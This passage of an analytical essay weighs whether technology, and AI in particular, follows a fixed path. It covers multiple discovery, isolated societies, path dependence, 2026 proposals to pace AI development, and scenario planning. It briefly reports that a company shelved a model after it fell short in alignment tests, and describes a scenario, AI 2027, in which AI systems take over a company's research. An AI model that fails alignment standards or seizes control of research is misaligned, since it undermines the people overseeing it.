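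| Inevitability | It will happen sooner or later | A possible future in which it never happens |
| Fatalism | It will happen whatever people do | An action that would prevent it |
| Predictability | Someone can forecast it better than a simple baseline | Forecasts that do no better than the baseline |

Weather is deterministic for practical purposes but hard to predict. Air and water follow known physical laws, yet nobody can say whether it will rain in a particular town a month from now, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless.

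Life insurers are in the opposite position. They don't know which of their customers will die next year, but they can forecast how many will. If each of 100,000 customers has an independent 1 percent chance of dying, the insurer should expect about 1,000 deaths, and in 95 percent of years the total will be between about 940 and 1,060. This works whether or not anything determines the individual deaths. (It fails in an epidemic, when the deaths are no longer independent.)

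An event can also be practically inevitable without being determined. Suppose a singularity had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, purely by luck. It would have a 92 percent chance of happening within fifty years and would be almost certain in the long run, but nothing would determine the year in which it happened.

Determinism does not imply fatalism, which is the much stronger claim that an outcome will happen whatever people do. When a driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, the braking makes a difference even if earlier causes made it certain, because the car would have crashed without it.

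Refuting determinism therefore does not refute a forecast. Even if historians proved that companies could have decided against building advanced AI, Kurzweil's 2029 date might still be right, because companies might predictably keep deciding to build it. A failed forecast doesn't refute determinism either. World population did not follow the curve that led to infinity in 2026, but this doesn't prove that birth rates could have been different, because the equation may have been wrong.

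This protects determinism from contrary evidence but makes it less useful. Whenever a predicted date is missed, a determinist can say that the forecaster misread the course of technology. To make the claim testable, the determinist has to say which course technology must take and what would count as a departure from it.

### What singularity authors claim

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think this is only likely, while strong ones think it is inevitable. The strong group includes Vinge, Kurzweil and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who make quite different claims.

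Vinge's 1983 article claims that the singularity is inevitable, and Fisher and Severini call it the first published statement of that view. Vinge wrote that the technical process behind the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important". He left the route open, whereas Heilbroner thought the order of the stages was fixed and left the dates open. Vinge's later argument from competition would fail if everyone stopped competing, so it isn't fatalism.

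Kurzweil's 2005 book goes beyond determinism to teleology, the view that history has a goal. He describes a process that creates ever more order, from the first atoms to the Singularity, as "the ultimate story of our world", and he writes of its "purpose". Determinism does not imply a goal, since a falling rock follows physical laws without aiming at the ground.

To get his date, Kurzweil needs only a more modest claim, that some replacement will arrive in time when a technology levels off, much as the insurer needs only the total number of deaths. But he has only a few past replacements to go on, far less evidence than the insurer gets from 100,000 customers and records of many earlier years.

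Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, is the hardest to classify. Fisher and Severini admit that the logic of his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* is difficult to pin down. At times he treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, which is the autonomy thesis. Elsewhere he explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives, all of which laws or prices could change. He also follows a chapter called "Containment Must Be Possible" with one that proposes ten steps towards containing the technology. He would have no reason to propose them if he believed that nothing people do could matter, so his position looks closer to Hughes's momentum than to hard determinism.

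Bostrom's version is conditional. In 2009 he wrote that humanity will reach what he calls a posthuman condition if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. The feasibility of superintelligence depends on nature, but people have some control over whether the trends continue, so his version allows that they could decide to stop them.

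Fisher and Severini's two groups sort authors by how confident they are, not by how deterministic their views are. A determinist who knows little about AI might give a singularity even odds, while someone who thinks history is full of chance might give it 99 percent, as in the example of the 5 percent yearly chance. The strong group also includes both Vinge, who claims that the singularity will come, and Kurzweil, who claims that the universe has a purpose, although Vinge's argument doesn't depend on the universe having one.

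They also suggest that teleological beliefs may have entered Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* through the expert surveys he used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. About 68 percent of the respondents came mainly from conferences run by the polls' creators, and only 31 percent of the people invited to the more recent of these surveys replied. These are good reasons to suspect that the sample favoured people who took human-level AI seriously, but they don't show that the respondents believed in a fixed course of history. Bostrom concluded that human-level AI was likely by mid-century, and the much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a similar date.

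### Who believes in determinism

Scholars mostly use "technological determinist" to describe someone else. Dafoe reviewed the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on technology and society, and concluded that it is mainly a critic's term for dismissing a claim. The sample covers the field where opposition to determinism is strongest, so it is weaker evidence of how economists or engineers use the term. A few scholars accept the label. In *Rethinking Science, Technology, and Social Change*, Schroeder (2007) argues explicitly for determinism, against the prevailing view that society shapes science and technology.

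Belief in determinism is much more common outside universities. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* reports that historians and sociologists of technology now find talk of inevitability "laughable", and contrasts them with a Forbes journalist who feared that tracking devices might "bring on Orwell's 1984". She concluded that "the damned thing is practically here" and did not call for new laws.

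The sociologist Sally Wyatt thinks scholars should study such beliefs instead of just refuting them. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), she points out that employers, for example, justify cutting jobs by appealing to technological progress. Her main objection, in a passage reproduced on the blog *for those interested in internet* (2012), is that determinism leaves no room for choice and so lets people deny responsibility for the technologies they develop. Dotson (2015) continues this work by examining the social conditions that lead citizens to see certain technologies as unavoidable.

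Wyatt's objection is strong against fatalism and the autonomy thesis but weak against the shaping thesis. If a technology will greatly change how people live, its developers bear more responsibility for it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) discusses a video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders titled "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders attributes as much power to technology as the Forbes journalist did, but his "could" leaves open whether this will happen.

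## Whether technology follows one path

The boldest recent case that technology follows one path comes from three founders of the American start-up Mechanize. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, at least to a first approximation. In their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever they choose now, and bans can delay a technology but not prevent it. They conclude that somebody will build AI agents that do entire jobs, so the only choice is whether to hasten their arrival or wait for others to build them.

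Mechanize sells tools for this automation. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* quotes Besiroglu's announcement that the company would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for that purpose. According to Fortune, all three founders came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

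In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) points to the job advertisement and argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it, just as Marx would not have needed to write a pamphlet urging a revolution he considered a law of history. This objection would succeed against fatalism, but Barnett and colleagues say only that automation will arrive, and engineers can still make it arrive sooner. Drago has a commercial interest too, since his company builds AI meant to work for individual people.

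They therefore accept that people influence when a technology arrives, but deny that people can decide whether it arrives or, beyond the details, what form it takes. Their case has four premises: inventions depend on earlier inventions, different people often make the same discovery, isolated societies develop similar technologies, and anyone who abstains from a technology loses out to competitors who adopt it.

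### How far earlier inventions fix later ones

Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues point out that inventions build on earlier ones, as the telescope built on lens grinding. They describe technology as a tree of such dependencies that people discover rather than design.

Dependencies rule out most conceivable orders of invention but still leave many. Suppose fifteen inventions form three chains of five, and each invention requires the one before it in its chain. Without dependencies, people could make them in about 1.3 trillion orders. The dependencies reduce that number to 756,756. In some of the remaining orders, people finish one chain before starting another, and in others they advance all three together. Links between the chains would reduce the number further, but only a single chain through all fifteen would reduce it to one.

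The choices that remain can matter a great deal. Drago points out that tools for attacking computers don't have to come before tools for defending them. Both depend on computers but not on each other, so governments and companies can fund the defences first. People who work on AI policy call this approach differential technological development.

Barnett and colleagues also claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that people made unusual choices in that process. Google published the design that such models are based on instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Other choices might have made the gap longer, though nobody can say by how much.

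Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and Drago notes that nobody built anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century. A plausible explanation is that few people in between had much use for such a device. That would mean the prerequisites are not enough, and invention also depends on what people want.

### Multiple discovery

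In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray separately filed almost identical telephone designs at the US patent office. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

Barnett and colleagues use these cases to support the sociologist Robert Merton's claim that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Merton collected 264 multiple discoveries. His list proves that several people can independently have the same idea, but it can't show how common that is, because it omits ideas that only one person had and ideas that nobody had.

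Later researchers, including the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, asked whether chance alone could produce such a list. Suppose many people search independently, and each has a small chance of making a given discovery. If people make a discovery μ times on average, the probability that exactly k people make it is

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. It implies that the ratio of discoveries made three times to those made twice is μ/3. Merton's list has 51 triple and 179 double discoveries, which gives a μ of about 0.85.

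| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected by chance, μ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.3 |

With this μ, 21 percent of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 36 percent would have one, and 43 percent would have none. So if chance alone explains multiples, there could be many of them even if people missed almost half of all possible discoveries.

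The bottom rows of the table contain more discoveries with many discoverers than the chance model predicts. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess in Merton's list, in Simonton's list of 1,434 cases, in a database of protein structures and in their own citation data. They conclude that Merton was wrong about the Poisson distribution but right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

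The second conclusion is weaker than the first. Li and colleagues drew their own data from 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. As evidence that a paper and its predecessor address the same problem, they report that the two share a field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent by chance. But their fields are as broad as molecular biology, and two papers can displace the same predecessor while reporting quite different findings.

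It is often hard to say whether two discoveries are the same. Historians used to credit about a dozen people with discovering the conservation of energy, but *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the view that this "is not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of them the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, which leaves 34 multiples in Merton's sense.

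Surveys of whole fields find far fewer cases of independent discovery than the famous examples suggest. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of them. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in one database before publication, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 percent of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that someone else finishes first on about 2.5 percent of projects. Among US patents, the rate was about 0.02 percent.

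If a researcher drops an idea and there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54 percent. This calculation treats all ideas alike, but the article concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be important and rare for the rest.

This would also explain the bottom rows of the table. If an average of five people would make a discovery, the chance that nobody makes it is less than 1 percent, but if the average is 0.03, the chance is 97 percent. A mixture of the two kinds produces a few discoveries with many discoverers and a large number that could easily never have happened. AI that can do a person's job belongs with the first kind, because many well-funded companies are trying to build it. Merton's argument therefore supports Barnett and colleagues' claim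 about AI better than their claim about technology in general.

Simultaneous discoverers usually share a great deal of knowledge. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry, though they had never heard of each other. New Things Under the Sun describes what happened when wars cut scientists off from one another. After 1914, citations to research from the other side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' papers moved further apart in topic in each year of the First World War. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis showed a Soviet colleague a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

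Even when people make the same discovery independently, the form it takes may not be inevitable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in mathematics. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues comment that science would still have advanced if Church's framework had become dominant.

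### What isolated societies had in common

The best evidence on whether technology follows a fixed path should come from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two had in common, including irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings, bureaucracies and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

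Their list has fewer independent cases than it appears to. The Spanish learned about zero from mathematicians writing in Arabic, who had learned about it from India. Ideas and goods had moved across Europe, Asia and North Africa for thousands of years, so the similarities between those regions are weak evidence of independent invention. The Americas are the one large separate case, and one case can't show how often societies converge.

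Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The llama is a poor example because llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the toys, and no society is known to have had both. The wheelbarrow is a better example, and it suggests that societies may converge on an idea and still differ for centuries in how they use it.

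Barnett and colleagues also compare technology to evolution, noting that vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. Drago replies that spiders have eight eyes and that millions of species have survived with other solutions. Convergence in nature shows that some solutions are good enough to appear more than once, but not that every lineage will find them.

A determinist could reply that premodern societies are a poor guide to modern technology. *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026) examines five ways to decide which societies count as technological civilizations and rejects them all. Counting only societies with familiar features such as monuments, roads and a standing army makes the argument for convergence circular, because every society that counts will have those features by definition. Looking for great works that survive is unreliable because survival depends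 on materials. In the second century the Kushans, in what is now Pakistan, built wooden towers that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. Maas also rejects judging societies by how well they treated their people or withstood their rivals.

The strongest of the five tests counts only what led to the Industrial Revolution. Heilbroner, who limited determinism to the age of markets, reasoned similarly. In a passage that Maas quotes, he says no "economic force field" guided technical change before capitalism. Maas objects that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Mining matters most if the cause was coal, but the printing press does if it was the exchange of ideas. Nobody can say which earlier inventions were essential without settling that dispute.

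Maas would accept evidence from all these societies, whether their technologies converged or diverged. This removes one bias, but a collection of surprising divergences has the same weakness as Merton's list of multiples, because someone chose the cases for being striking. A fair test would sample societies first and then look at their technologies.

*Rise of the war machines*, by Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, tracks weapons, armour and fortifications in a sample of societies over the almost 10,000 years leading up to the Industrial Revolution. World population, connections between regions, and key advances such as ironworking and horse riding predicted progress in military technology well, but the size of a state and the sophistication of its government did not. The actions of individual governments therefore seem to have made little difference to military technology in the long run.

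### Competition between states and companies

Competition should matter most for weapons. Dafoe uses competition to explain why societies end up with similar technologies, in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies organise themselves and use technology in many different ways, some of which make them richer or better at war. Other societies copy these ways or lose territory and trade to those that do. Eventually the surviving societies resemble one another, even if nobody planned it and few people like the result.

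This is why Dafoe finds determinism more convincing at large scales. One country can refuse a technology while its rivals are weak or far away. Japan's rulers let gun-making dwindle after unifying the country in the seventeenth century, and this did them no harm until American warships arrived in 1853. It would have looked like a free choice to someone studying Japan in 1750, even though guns spread to armies almost everywhere between 1500 and 1900. This also fits Drago's examples of peoples in Africa, Asia and the Americas, many of whom, he writes, never formed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them.

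Societies that fall behind their competitors suffer for it, but they don't always adapt. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) asks why Japan modernised its state in the late nineteenth century when China failed to. Both were under pressure from the same Western powers. China lost a war to Japan in 1895, and its dynasty fell in 1912. China eventually industrialised, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict, but the delay shaped the lives of several generations.

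The mechanism depends on rivals who gain by going ahead. It weakens, and restraint could work, if all of them agree to stop and can check on one another. Societies have varied widely in how well they can make such agreements, and Dafoe's argument is compatible with their getting better at it.

### When societies have held back

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but they attribute this to the availability of substitutes, since a country without reactors can burn coal or gas at a similar cost. They think a fair test has to involve a technology with no substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

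The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the view that technology follows one path. States built the bomb, and none with serious enemies has given it up while those enemies kept theirs. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have it in the 1970s, and today nine do. Sweden, South Korea and Brazil ended their programmes, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Some countries without the bomb rely on an ally's weapons, so they have not given up the advantage entirely. Still, treaties, inspections and pressure from allies appear to have limited how many states have the bomb.

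Their other examples show how hard it is to keep knowledge in one place. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for officials, but encryption software spread across the internet within about five years.

China kept silk-making from the West for many centuries, even though anyone who copied it could have made a fortune. Making silk required live silkworms and skills that few outsiders had, while anyone could copy encryption software for free. AI is partly like both. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count, but anyone who gets hold of the trained model's file can copy it.

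Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case. They say it appears to be a genuine counterexample, but argue that it proves little because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. A critic could answer that copies of the most gifted scientists would give a patient country an immense advantage. Even if cloning does arrive one day, thirty years of similar restraint in AI would move a singularity from 2045 to 2075.

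The claim narrows over the course of the essay. At first, technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but by the end, restraint fails only against those that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that this can't be tested, because whether a technology's advantage was decisive is inferred from whether people developed it.

The objection is right about how the essay treats its cases, but the claim could be tested if someone said beforehand which technologies offer a decisive advantage, to whom and how soon. This is sometimes possible. By 1940 several governments could see the advantage an atomic bomb would give the first country to have one.

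President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States abstained for two decades while its main rival cheated, and it did not lose the Cold War, though a determinist could still cite the Soviet programme as proof that bans fail. Officials in the two countries seem to have judged the value of the same weapons very differently, so an outsider could hardly have known in advance whether the weapons would matter militarily.

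Barnett and colleagues do claim in advance that one use of AI, the full automation of work, is a technology with a decisive advantage. But they give no deadline, so no delay, however long, would prove them wrong.

### Bicycles, keyboards and solar panels

Historians and economists who reject a single path draw much of their evidence from ordinary products. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed directly to its front wheel. The young men who raced it thought it fast and daring, but many women and older riders thought it dangerous. Each group wanted different changes, so inventors tried many designs. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, and racers laughed at it until bicycles with air tyres began to win races. Pinch and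 Bijker conclude that people first have to settle what a design is supposed to do, so its success can't be explained by saying that it "works".

The history of the bicycle also supports a determinist reading. When the pedals are fixed to the wheel, each turn moves the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference, which is 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. A wheel 0.7 metres across covers only 2.2 metres, but a chain that turns it twice per pedal turn raises this to 4.4 metres. Once engineers could make a good chain, riders no longer had to sit high above the road to go fast. Although social groups explain the detours well, engineering may explain why nearly all bicycles ended up with two wheels of similar size.

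Path dependence is the tendency of early, sometimes accidental choices to determine which technology prevails. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled it mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer gets a value of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. The bonus represents benefits such as spare parts, training and improvements.

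A buyer who prefers A will switch to B once B is more than four buyers ahead, because the extra bonus then exceeds the difference of 2. Everyone after that buys B. The same happens in reverse if A gets that far ahead. Until then, the lead follows a random walk, and it takes 25 buyers on average for one technology to get five ahead. Each has an even chance of winning, so an observer can predict that one will take over the market but not which one. Without the bonus, the market would stay split roughly in half.

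The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that its layout suited the mechanics of early typewriters and survived because typists had learned it and employers bought machines for the typists they could hire. He cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout soon paid for itself. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. They argued that markets rarely get stuck with a technology when a clearly better one is available.

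Their criticism is strong, but it is about whether path dependence leads to bad outcomes. To refute the claim that technology follows one path, it is enough to show that two outcomes were possible. If the Dvorak keyboard is about as good as QWERTY, then typing had at least two efficient solutions and historical events determined which one was adopted, contrary to what Barnett and colleagues say often happens. The stakes in this example are admittedly low.

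Drago's main example of steering technology is energy. Governments subsidised solar panels for decades while they were far too expensive to compete. More production made the panels cheaper, which attracted more buyers. One of Arthur's examples shows why the timing of such support matters. The first user of technology A gets a value of 10, while the first user of B gets only 4. Each earlier user of A adds 0.1 to its value, and each earlier user of B adds 0.3. B would be better in the long run if people adopted it, but the first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that.

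In this model, a government can steer buyers to B at any time by paying them the difference until B can compete by itself, but waiting raises the cost. If it starts before anyone uses A, it has to support 20 buyers at a total cost of 63. If it waits until 50 people use A, it has to support 37 buyers at a total cost of 207.

Solar power may have been bound to become cheap eventually, as a determinist could say, but carbon dioxide from coal burned during a delay would have stayed in the air. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by someone who accepts much of technological determinism, uses the end of the British Empire to make the general point that countries reaching the same end by different routes can be in very different condition when they get there. Britain's colonies were going to become independent sooner or later, but Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully,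 while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths.

### Slowing and steering AI in 2026

One question about the form AI will take is whether it will replace workers or assist them. Barnett and colleagues argue that replacement must prevail because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. Drago expects a large market for tools that keep people competitive, and thinks wide use could make such tools improve faster, as it did with solar panels. He wants AI that works for one person, uses that person's knowledge and earns money for them.

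Drago also wrote in October 2025 that assistance was then more useful than automation, and cited a description of existing agents as "slop". This assessment is now out of date, as OpenAI's figures on its research agents show. But Arthur's model suggests that companies and governments can still influence the mix of assistance and automation, though this becomes more expensive as firms reorganise around one kind of AI.

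People inside the AI industry have tried to influence the timing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

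Even a wait that short would change the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the doubling time starts at two years and halves with each doubling, so speed reaches infinity after four years. If developers had to wait 75 days after every doubling, the first ten doublings would take about six years, and after that there could never be more than five a year. Growth would still be extremely fast, but it would be exponential and would not reach infinity in a finite time.

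The proposals also fit Dafoe's mechanism. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so its leaders have a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call in September. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a less flattering explanation when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Either motive would lead to the same proposals, so the motive can't be inferred from them.

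Companies sometimes hold back on their own for short periods. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Most of the proposals in Congress would also affect timing and form. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by 4 December. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) discusses a fourth, which goes much further.

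| Proposal | Main measures | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator and evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | Timing and form |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Timing and form |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, developer liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Timing and form |
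| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Whether it arrives in the United States |

The pace of politics limits what laws such as the SAFE AI Act can do. Most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If AI progress stays at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

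Barnett and colleagues could accept nearly everything in the table, because they already grant that people can delay and regulate a technology. But delay matters more than they acknowledge in their essay. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett gave a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years, and two in three within a hundred. A society that expects this has good reason to want time to decide how people will live without adequate wages.

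Only the ban would challenge their claim that the technology will arrive whatever people do. It would bind only companies in the United States, so developers elsewhere could continue, and they would gain more by doing so once their strongest competitors had stopped. A lasting ban would need other countries to join and a way to check compliance. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that training now requires, but this would get harder as costs fell. At Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, a system that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $6 million in two years and less than $500,000 in three.

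## Planning with several scenarios

Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree about a singularity, because laws take years to pass and colleges take years to change what they teach. Scenario planning lets them prepare without an agreed forecast. Planners describe several possible futures, test a decision in each, and look for a plan that works reasonably well in all of them.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

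Herman Kahn was a physicist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In the 1950s he wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. He called them "scenarios", a word he took from film-making. He wanted them to make officials think through cases they preferred to avoid, not to predict what would happen. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener began with a "surprise-free" projection, in which current trends continued, though they thought such a future very unlikely. They then described variations on it.

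Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell and described the results in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. His team's first scenarios simply combined high and low values of obvious uncertainties, and managers could do little with them. Wack then looked for events that were already on their way. He compared them to a flood that follows heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, people downstream can know that the flood will reach them, and roughly when.

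Demand for oil was growing fast, and the United States could no longer meet its own needs. Producers such as Saudi Arabia earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack concluded that a steep price rise was coming, though he could not say what would set it off. In 1972 his team gave Shell's managers scenarios that included such a shock. The team also found that oil would stay cheap only if several "miracles" happened at once.

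War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and by January the official price of Gulf oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to $11.65. Writers on management often credit Shell's scenarios with helping it react faster than its rivals. Wack, more modestly, wrote that the 1972 scenarios had interested managers but failed to change what much of the company did. Shell is also a single case, and it became famous because its scenarios turned out well.

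### How planners build and use scenarios

Suppose an education ministry runs colleges that train people for office work, and AI may soon do much of that work. Its planners could go through five steps:

1. Fix the decision. "How should we prepare for AI?" is too broad to test. The ministry has to decide how many office courses to fund from 2027 to 2032, and whether to put up new buildings for them.
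2. Separate what is settled from what is uncertain. Everyone who will turn 18 in 2032 is already about twelve, so the number of applicants is fairly predictable. The amount of office work left for them is not.
3. Build a few contrasting futures. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four combinations, and planners drop any that contradict themselves.
4. Test each plan in each future. A new building that looks sensible if offices keep hiring may stand empty if they stop.
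5. Choose signposts, which are measurements that would show early on which future is arriving.

Wack's experience suggests that the second step matters most. If planners skip it, they get high, low and middle cases, and managers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast.

### Experiments on whether it helps

Only a few researchers have tested scenario planning in experiments. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that management students who had worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are far too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. The students' decisions also got better ratings than decisions made with other planning tools, but the exercise could not show how those decisions would have turned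 out.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experienced professionals judging long-term transport investments. Using several scenarios led them to prefer flexible investments, ones they could expand or change later, but did not make them more or less confident overall.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can also do harm. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the different possibilities added up to well over 100 percent, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who had otherwise forecast best.

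The experiments therefore support using scenarios to choose between plans, but provide no evidence that reading them makes people better at estimating how likely each scenario is.

### Why detail persuades

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break together.

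The larger figure can't be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the break. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the break a cause, which makes the story easier to believe, but each added event is one more thing that has to happen.

A long scenario can be much less likely than any of its steps. If a scenario has eight independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. The same is true if the steps are not independent but each has an 80 percent chance given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance can be as high as 80 percent if a single cause makes all the steps happen or fail together. A reader who finds every step convincing may feel that the whole scenario is about 80 percent likely even when the right answer is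 17 percent.

One remedy is to count cases. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of men. When asked for percentages, 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 percent did. A planner can similarly ask how many of 100 possible futures contain the first step of a scenario, how many of those contain the next, and so on.

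An outcome can be likely even when each scenario leading to it is unlikely. A singularity could arrive by many routes, so it is at least as likely as any one scenario in which it happens, and may be much more likely.

### *AI 2027* as a single detailed path

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent story about an intelligence explosion, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems take over its research. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, one in which companies race on and one in which they slow down.

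*AI 2027* has the stated goal of "predictive accuracy" but also calls its story "one of many possible futures", so it is part forecast and part scenario. Eli Lifland, who worked on it, discussed the conflict between these aims in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even if each is unlikely.

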